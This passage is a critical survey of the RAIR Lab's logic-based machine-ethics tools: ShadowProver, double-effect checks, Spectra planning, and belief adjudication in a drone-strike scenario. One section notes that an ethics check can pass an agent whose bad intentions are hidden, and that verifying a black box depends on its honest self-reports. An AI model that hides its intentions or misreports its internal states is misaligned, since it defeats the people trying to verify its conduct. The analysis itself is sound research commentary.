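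One advantage of removing whole objects is that it addresses the "problem of closeness", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the criticisms of the doctrine. Somebody who pushes P3 could claim to have intended only that P3's body should stop the trolley, not that P3 should die. The removal test blocks this excuse because it does not separate the death from the body. The painkiller and firefighter cases show the drawback of not separating them.

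The two trolley runs show that a program can compute the conditions in a few seconds and that, with suitable premises, the conditions give the expected verdicts. The runs are weak evidence that the conditions would sort new cases correctly, because the authors wrote all the premises by hand, including the obligation and the utilities, and the difference in verdict depends on a single test applied to a single pair.

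Hauser and colleagues describe four of their 19 dilemmas in detail, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also took only the first two of these. In the third, most people approve of switching even though the harm is a means. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect to allow such acts, provided the agent does not intend the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that their version subsumes Kamm's, but F4 as it stands would reject switching in the third dilemma. Dropping F4 would not help much, because pushing P3 would then pass too.

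### Permission by failure to prove

F1, in its corrected form, and F3b both require that something *not* be provable, so the prover's limits are a safety problem. Suppose a hospital's rules forbid giving a drug to anyone allergic to a related drug, and the proof that this patient falls under the rule takes a dozen steps. If ShadowProver runs out of time, or its loop never finds the proof, it reports no prohibition and the action passes F1. Under F2 and F3a, a missed proof instead makes the robot wrongly reject the action. That is often the safer error, but with a runaway trolley it means someone dies who could have been saved.

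F4 may not be the safer kind of condition it appears to be. It requires a proof that the harm is not a means, but the formalization defines only when something is a means, which is when there is a proof that the good effect disappears once that thing is removed. The natural way to establish that the harm is not a means is to search for such a proof and fail.

F1 reverses the burden of proof in the lab's 2006 proposal, which required a proof that an action is permissible. Requiring Γ ⊢ ¬O(…), the printed formula for F1 with "provable" in place of "not provable", would restore the 2006 requirement. But someone would then have to write axioms from which the robot could prove that every harmless action is allowed. An easier precaution would be to treat a timeout as a refusal and accept "no prohibition found" only when the search has finished.

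### The missing clause

*Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* fills the gap left by F5. It splits C5 into a desire and a belief. The agent desires to be in a different situation, in which at least one action is permitted and has no bad effects. The agent also believes that, if it were in such a situation, it would not perform the action the doctrine now allows. An ordinary "if … then" can't express this belief, because in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its first half is false.

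The paper's rule for counterfactuals allows a proof to drop some assumptions. "If φ were the case, ψ would be" is provable from a set of assumptions Γ if some subset of Γ is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ. It is also provable if φ contradicts itself. Suppose that Γ contains "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human". If we keep only the first and add "Socrates is not mortal", we can prove that he is not human. This gives the paper's example, "if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human".

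However, the rule does not restrict which assumptions to drop. Keeping only "Socrates is human" yields "if Socrates were not mortal, he would be human", so two opposite counterfactuals are both provable. A proof that the agent would refrain in a better situation therefore doesn't rule out an equally good proof that it would go ahead.

Proving the desire took about 0.78 seconds, and proving the belief took 8.378. The premises included common knowledge that an agent outside a dilemma will perform an action with only good effects, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The tests also included 16 small problems with 2 to 15 premises each. A true counterfactual took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 0.17 seconds for an ordinary conditional with the same first half. In the worst case, the program has to search every subset of the premises, and 15 premises have 32,768 subsets.

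It also has to check that each subset is consistent, which no program can do in general. The implementation searches for a contradiction up to a time limit and assumes consistency if it finds none. If it misses a contradiction, it could prove a false counterfactual, so a timeout can lead to a wrong proof as well as a missing one.

### Access to a system's intentions

F3b has another weakness that even a perfect prover would not fix. If an agent has a bad intention but Γ does not include it, the intention is unprovable and the agent passes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show why this matters with two self-driving cars that have the same utility function and the same available actions. The second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Each car has to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. Only the first car complies with the doctrine, although an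 observer would see no difference between them.

The authors argue that utilities alone don't determine intentions. Most people would value winning a million dollars highly, but they don't intend to win it, because they know that it is out of reach. The authors think that intentions depend at least on utility and the perceived chance of success, and they regard how motives become intentions as an open question.

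They therefore require any system under test to expose both what it intends and what it is forbidden to do. A planner with an explicit goal easily meets the first requirement, since the goal can serve as its intention. A system that only maximises a reward does not, so they suggest adding goal states. A black box, which takes in observations and puts out actions, is impossible to verify. Its users could have it state its intentions in words, but the authors warn that the check would then rely on "the system's honest reporting of its internal states". According to their abstract, a double effect layer could also check a deep neural network that exposes a few parameters, but the paper doesn't explain how to read an intention off a network.

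Agents also cannot reason about the doctrine themselves. The full test cannot be expressed in DCEC because its definition refers to what is provable, so DCEC has no formula for "Ann knows that Bob's action passes the test". A robot's action could pass the check without the robot being able to represent that fact or tell a colleague about it.

### Self-sacrifice, virtue and weakness of will

The original doctrine does not account for self-sacrifice. Somebody who jumps in front of the trolley to stop it uses harm as a means, just as somebody who pushes P3 does. Govindarajulu and colleagues allow self-sacrifice through the exception to C4 for harm only to oneself. The exception would also permit the firefighter to burn her own hand, but it would not permit a commander to send her in.

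Their revised version also changes C1 and C2 to require the agent to believe that the action is not forbidden and that its net benefit is large enough. Requiring a belief is stricter than requiring the absence of a proof, but an agent with false beliefs can now pass. The team simulated self-sacrifice in software and was still working on physical simulations.

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, turned to virtue ethics, in which the right action is the one a virtuous person would perform. They followed Linda Zagzebski, who holds that people learn virtue from those they admire. In their formalisation, one agent admires another's action if it is pleased and believes that the action had positive total utility, calculated with the same sum as in F2. After enough such episodes, the other agent becomes an exemplar. The learner then looks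 for traits, each pairing a situation with a type of action. For example, it generalises "when talking with Jack, be honest" and "when talking with Jill, be honest" to "when talking with anyone, be honest".

They extended ShadowProver with the new rules and ran a small marketplace simulation. A seller truthfully describes one item as new and another as old while a second agent watches. When asked about a third item, the second agent also answers truthfully. ShadowProver derived this answer in 3.6 seconds. The simulation skipped the first step of the theory because the input already stated that the second agent regarded the seller as an exemplar. The trait the second agent learned is also narrower than honesty. It says what it believes when doing so has positive utility, but the trait doesn't specify what it does when the truth is unwelcome.

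Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a virtue in words as a trait that at least *n* virtuous agents share, but their formula omits "virtuous", so any sufficiently common vice would qualify. They also leave open where the utilities come from and how to handle uncertainty.

*Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, an earlier paper by Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014), is about weakness of will, or *akrasia*. It starts from a man called Jones who knows he ought not to drink himself unconscious, sincerely wants not to, and does it anyway. The paper uses a dialect of DCEC but predates the first references to ShadowProver, so it is evidence about DCEC and not about ShadowProver.

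Jones would be hard to describe with the later rules. The obligation-to-intention rule implies that he intends not to drink that much. Under another rule in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, an agent who intends something later perceives that it is so, and perceptions in DCEC are always true. Jones therefore does not drink too much, which contradicts the story. The authors acknowledge that these rules leave out agents who fail to carry out their intentions, so a formal account of Jones would have to weaken at least one of the rules.

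## Using the prover in planners, robots and systems that weigh conflicting reports

The double effect check tests an action that somebody has already proposed. The RAIR Lab has also built ShadowProver into programs that look for suitable actions, and into programs that work out what to believe when their sources disagree.

### Other provers and proof editors

TALOS, the RAIR Lab's other DCEC prover, is written in Python and uses the first-order prover SPASS instead of SNARK, according to the lab's *Talos* repository. The lab's *Computational Reasoners* lists TALOS as a web service, while ShadowProver runs on the user's machine. The lab also lists MATR, a general-purpose natural-deduction prover for many logics.

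The RAIR Lab built ShadowProver into HyperSlate, a proof editor in the Slate family. According to the lab's *Graphical Interactive Theorem Provers*, Slate programs display proofs as graphs, in which formulae are the nodes and arrows lead from premises to conclusions and never form a loop. A graph is little help to someone without training in logic, and the lab's *Publication List* includes a 2022 conference paper by Michael Giancola and Bringsjord on explaining modal proofs in English.

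### Planning with beliefs

Spectra is a planner, a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It extends STRIPS, a classic approach in which each action has preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. According to the RAIR Lab's *Spectra* repository, states and actions can contain any DCEC formula, so a goal can be about somebody's beliefs. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* gives the example "Jack believes that Jill believes there is one block on the table."

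At each stage of the search for a plan, ShadowProver tests whether the current state proves the goal, and it finds the actions whose preconditions the state proves. Each action in a finished plan therefore comes with a proof that the agent can perform it, as the RAIR Lab's *Automated Cognitive Planning and Plan Recognition* points out.

In *Spectra*, Rozek and Bringsjord (2024) give an example with three agents, *a*, *b* and *c*, who start in the left-hand of two rooms. The goal is that *b* believes *a*'s secret, *c* does not, and *a* believes that *b* does. Spectra found two plans. Either *c* moves to the right-hand room and *a* tells *b* the secret, or *a* and *b* move there and leave *c* behind.

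Spectra can also plan with incomplete information about the starting situation. Suppose an agent knows that one of two combinations opens a safe, but not which one. After the agent has tried both, the prover can show that the safe is open by considering each possibility in turn.

An action that adds "*b* believes the secret" must also delete "*b* does not believe the secret". If it doesn't, the state contains a contradiction, every goal follows from it, and Spectra will report success. Deletion also removes only the formulae listed, so a fact survives if the remaining formulae still imply it.

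Speed is another concern. Spectra's search has no estimate of how far a state is from the goal, so it tries plans in order of increasing cost. For larger problems, Govindarajulu's *Spectra* page suggests using reusable patterns of proof, which preserve soundness, or special-purpose code, which can bypass strict formal reasoning. Such code would weaken the guarantee that a proof supports every action.

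The only timing for Spectra and ShadowProver working together comes from *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems*, which describes a meeting room with microphones and screens. Two people are arranging three blocks, A, B and C. One of them sets the goal of putting C on B and leaves. The other changes the goal to putting A on C, and does so. When the first person returns and tries to move A to the table, the system infers that he still believes the old goal is in place. It then displays the two goals side by side, with a plan for each. This took about 748 milliseconds on average, including network delays and several calls to both programs. The paper claims that the approach scales well to more blocks but gives no timings for larger problems.

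The room's formal rules are too broad for an actual meeting. One requires the room to tell people anything it believes and they do not. The rule has no exceptions for privacy or relevance, so the room would have to repeat every confidential remark it overheard.

### Why deduction cannot settle conflicting reports

Suppose Alice looks at a table and reports a blue cube, while Bob, standing next to her, reports an orange sphere. Bringsjord and colleagues use this example in their 2024 paper to show why they need more than deduction. If there is only one object on the table, a deductive prover can show that the reports conflict, but it cannot determine which to prefer. Further evidence, such as a third witness who saw a cube, would not resolve the contradiction, because ordinary logic is *monotonic*, meaning that new premises never remove an old conclusion.

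The lab's program for such cases is ShadowAdjudicator, of which Giancola is the lead developer. It builds arguments for competing claims and compares their strength, leaving the purely deductive steps to ShadowProver. Its logic, IDCEC, attaches one of eleven likelihoods to each belief:

| Level | Meaning | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Certain | −5 | Certainly not |
| 4 | Evident | −4 | Evidently not |
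| 3 | Overwhelmingly likely | −3 | Overwhelmingly unlikely |
| 2 | Likely | −2 | Unlikely |
| 1 | More likely than not | −1 | More unlikely than not |
| 0 | Counterbalanced | | |

An agent believes what it perceives at level 4 and what it only hears from someone else at level 1. Level 5 is for mathematics. If a robot sees a cube and Bob tells it about a sphere, the belief about the cube prevails because level 4 outranks level 1. But if the robot has only Alice's word against Bob's, both claims are at level 1, and these rules do not break the tie.

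IDCEC also keeps DCEC's rules, including one that treats every perception as correct. A program that handles faulty sensors has to drop or restrict that rule.

When an agent draws a conclusion from several beliefs, the conclusion is only as likely as the weakest of them:

If an agent a believes φ₁, …, φₘ at time t with strengths σ₁, …, σₘ, and these beliefs together prove φ without contradicting one another, then a also believes φ at time t, with the strength of the weakest of those beliefs, written B^min(σ₁, …, σₘ)(a, t, φ).

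The superscripts are levels from 0 to 5. If a robot sees smoke in a ward, which gives level 4, and a nurse tells it that smoke there means a patient needs moving, which gives level 1, the robot believes at level 1 that a patient needs moving.

The rule is easy to follow, but it ignores the number of premises. If level 3 corresponded to a probability of 95%, ten independent premises at that level would all be true only about 60% of the time, yet the rule would still put their conjunction at level 3. Bringsjord and colleagues avoid treating levels as probabilities because people rarely reason with probabilities and often do it badly, but the problem remains for a robot that acts on long arguments.

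IDCEC also lets beliefs lapse. A belief carries over to a later time unless the program can prove that the agent no longer holds it at that level. This is an improvement on DCEC, but an outdated belief can remain if the prover runs out of time.

The 2024 paper's first test is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three, but most people think it makes no difference. ShadowAdjudicator produced an argument for each view. The argument for switching relies on what the contestant perceives, so it reaches level 4. The other argument assumes that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize. Bringsjord and colleagues give this step level 1 because its only support is that many people say so. The likelihood rules did not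 expose the error in this step, so the correct argument wins only because they classified the step as hearsay.

### Drones and a radar disagree

Bringsjord and colleagues had tried a simpler system in 2021, with four positive levels instead of eleven. In their scenario, a NATO squad must decide whether to destroy a former hospital. Terrorists may be preparing an attack there, but civilians may also be inside. An adjudicator program collects reports from the squad's sensors and applies the doctrine of double effect. Bringsjord and colleagues treat every clause of the doctrine as settled except the one about net benefit, so the reports matter only for that clause.

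The levels measure how strongly the adjudicator believes a claim:

- **Level 1:** it believes that at least one other agent believes the claim.
- **Level 2:** it also finds believing the claim more reasonable than withholding judgement.
- **Level 3:** it also finds believing the claim more reasonable than believing the opposite.
- **Level 4:** it believes that every agent believes the claim.

The claim here is that destroying the building would *not* bring enough net benefit. A high-altitude drone detects nobody and concludes that the building is empty. A faulty low-altitude drone reports that the same person is both inside and not inside, and the adjudicator treats this contradiction as withholding judgement. A wall-penetrating radar then detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. After the squad repairs the low-altitude drone, it sees through a window that the two are civilians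 with a car engine.

The adjudicator's belief goes from level 3 to 2, then 1, then back to 3. The adjudicator concludes that the strike fails the net benefit clause, so the doctrine does not permit it. The paper does not specify how strong a belief must be to permit or block a strike. This omission matters most after the radar report, when the case against destroying a building with two civilians inside is weakest.

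ShadowProver took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds per sensor to derive what the adjudicator believes about that sensor's beliefs. These times cover only the part of the reasoning that had been implemented.

The published levels do not follow from the definitions. In words, the authors explain that one view is more reasonable than another if more agents hold it. Their formula requires only that, for every agent on the other side, there is some agent on this side. The same agent can serve every time, so one believer could offset a hundred opponents. The two versions give different results:

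| After the report from | Published level | Counting agents | Using the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty low-altitude drone | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Radar | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Repaired low-altitude drone | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These calculations leave out level 4, which a single unopposed report would otherwise reach immediately. Counting agents fits the published levels better, but it gives level 1 after the faulty drone's report, because one agent believes the claim and one withholds judgement. Neither version ever gives level 2.

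### Counting agents or weighing arguments

Bringsjord and colleagues expected critics to cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, every method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking either violates one of a few reasonable conditions or makes one voter a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Christian List and Franz Dietrich proved similar results for combining judgements about what is true.

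The authors reply that their sensors supply arguments as well as preferences or verdicts, and that the adjudicator can set aside a claim when another agent has a stronger argument. They say this happens in the drone scenario. But the definition of reasonableness refers only to which agents hold which view, not to the quality of their arguments.

They also reply that the adjudicator is a kind of benevolent dictator, so Arrow's condition does not apply. But Arrow's dictator is one of the voters, and the adjudicator has no vote in the scenario, so it is better understood as the method of combining votes.

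Arrow's theorem does not threaten the scenario anyway, because the net benefit clause is a single yes-or-no question. The difficulty with combining judgements appears when we ask what the final reports imply about the building:

| | Anyone inside? | Attackers inside? | Civilians inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | No | No | No |
| Radar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repaired low-altitude drone | Yes | No | Yes |
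| Majority | Yes | No | No |

Under majority voting, the conclusion is that there are people inside who are neither attackers nor civilians, which is impossible if everyone who isn't an attacker is a civilian. The two drones agree that the strike would bring too little benefit, but for incompatible reasons. A system that weighed arguments would give the high-altitude drone's verdict less weight because two other sensors had contradicted the reason for it.

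The 2024 paper reworks the scenario as a simulation with IDCEC's levels. The adjudicator multiplies each sensor's level by a weight, which is ½ for the low-altitude drone and ¼ for the other two, and takes the maximum. When the radar perceives a threat, 4 × ¼ gives level 1. When the low-altitude drone later perceives a harmless engine, −4 × ½ gives −2, and the paper reports −2 as the final belief. But the maximum of 1, 0 and −2 is 1, so the published answer follows only if the rule picks the value furthest from zero. Whoever writes the problem also has to choose the weights, which reflect how much to trust each sensor, not the argument behind its report.

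### A robot in fog

In the 2024 paper, the lab's physical robot, PERI.2, plays Meta-Forms, a puzzle in which the player places nine coloured shapes on a three-by-three board using picture clues. The robot turns each clue into a formula, such as the belief that the blue square belongs in position 1, 2, 4 or 5. Once further clues rule out the other positions, the robot proves that the square belongs in position 4, forms the intention to put it there, and does so.

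The team then used a fog machine to hide three clues. Without those premises, the robot could no longer narrow down the alternatives, so it found no proof and did not solve the puzzle.

Stopping was the right response, since the visible clues did not determine the answer. But the fog only hid information. A robot that misread a blue square as green, or a 4 as a 5, could find a valid proof of the wrong move. The fog test covers only one puzzle and doesn't show how PERI.2 would handle such errors.

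### Perception and hand-written knowledge

Bringsjord and colleagues anticipated the objection that their reasoning begins only after the hard work of perception is done. In 2021 they agreed that human-level perception in robots was close to science fiction and admitted taking liberties with it in the drone scenario. They saw perception as a job for other researchers, whose systems would supply formulae to theirs. The 2024 simulation partly addresses this by connecting the adjudicator to ARCADIA, a program that models human attention. When dust blocks the low-altitude drone's view, its attention shifts to the dust cloud, and the adjudicator remains at level 0.

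The objection about hand-written knowledge is harder to answer. The hope that reasoning could supply new beliefs rests on what Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019), in *Learning Ex Nihilo*, call learning "from nothing". An agent asks itself a question, searches for a proof or argument that answers it, and adds the answer to what it knows. In their example, a dinner guest who has never heard of Louis Roederer sees the name on a bottle, notices bubbles in his glass and works out that he is drinking expensive champagne.

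The guest can do this only because he already knows which countries make sparkling wine and recognises the name as French. Such reasoning can extend an agent's knowledge, but somebody still has to supply the knowledge it starts with. It also requires arguments by analogy and to the best explanation, which ShadowProver's deductive rules don't cover.

Language models can also supply formulae. The lab has been interested in translating English into logic since at least 2013, when Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and John Licato published a workshop paper on the subject. In the lab's meeting room, IBM's Watson Assistant used a simpler method, picking out the purpose and keywords of a spoken command. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes several more recent systems in which a language model translates a whole problem into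 symbols and a prover solves it.

Their own program, ProverGen, works in the opposite direction. Prover9, a first-order prover, determines which statements in a set of formulae are true, and a language model puts the formulae into English. The resulting 1,500 problems have matching English and symbolic versions, so they could also be used to test translation into logic. But they are all first-order, so they would not test whether a model can distinguish what Ann believes from what is true, or tell whether "there is a moment" belongs inside or outside John's belief.

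A prover cannot check whether a formula means the same as the original sentence. DCEC's types rule out some nonsense, but if a nurse told a patient about an allergy, they would accept a translation in which the patient told the nurse, because both are agents.
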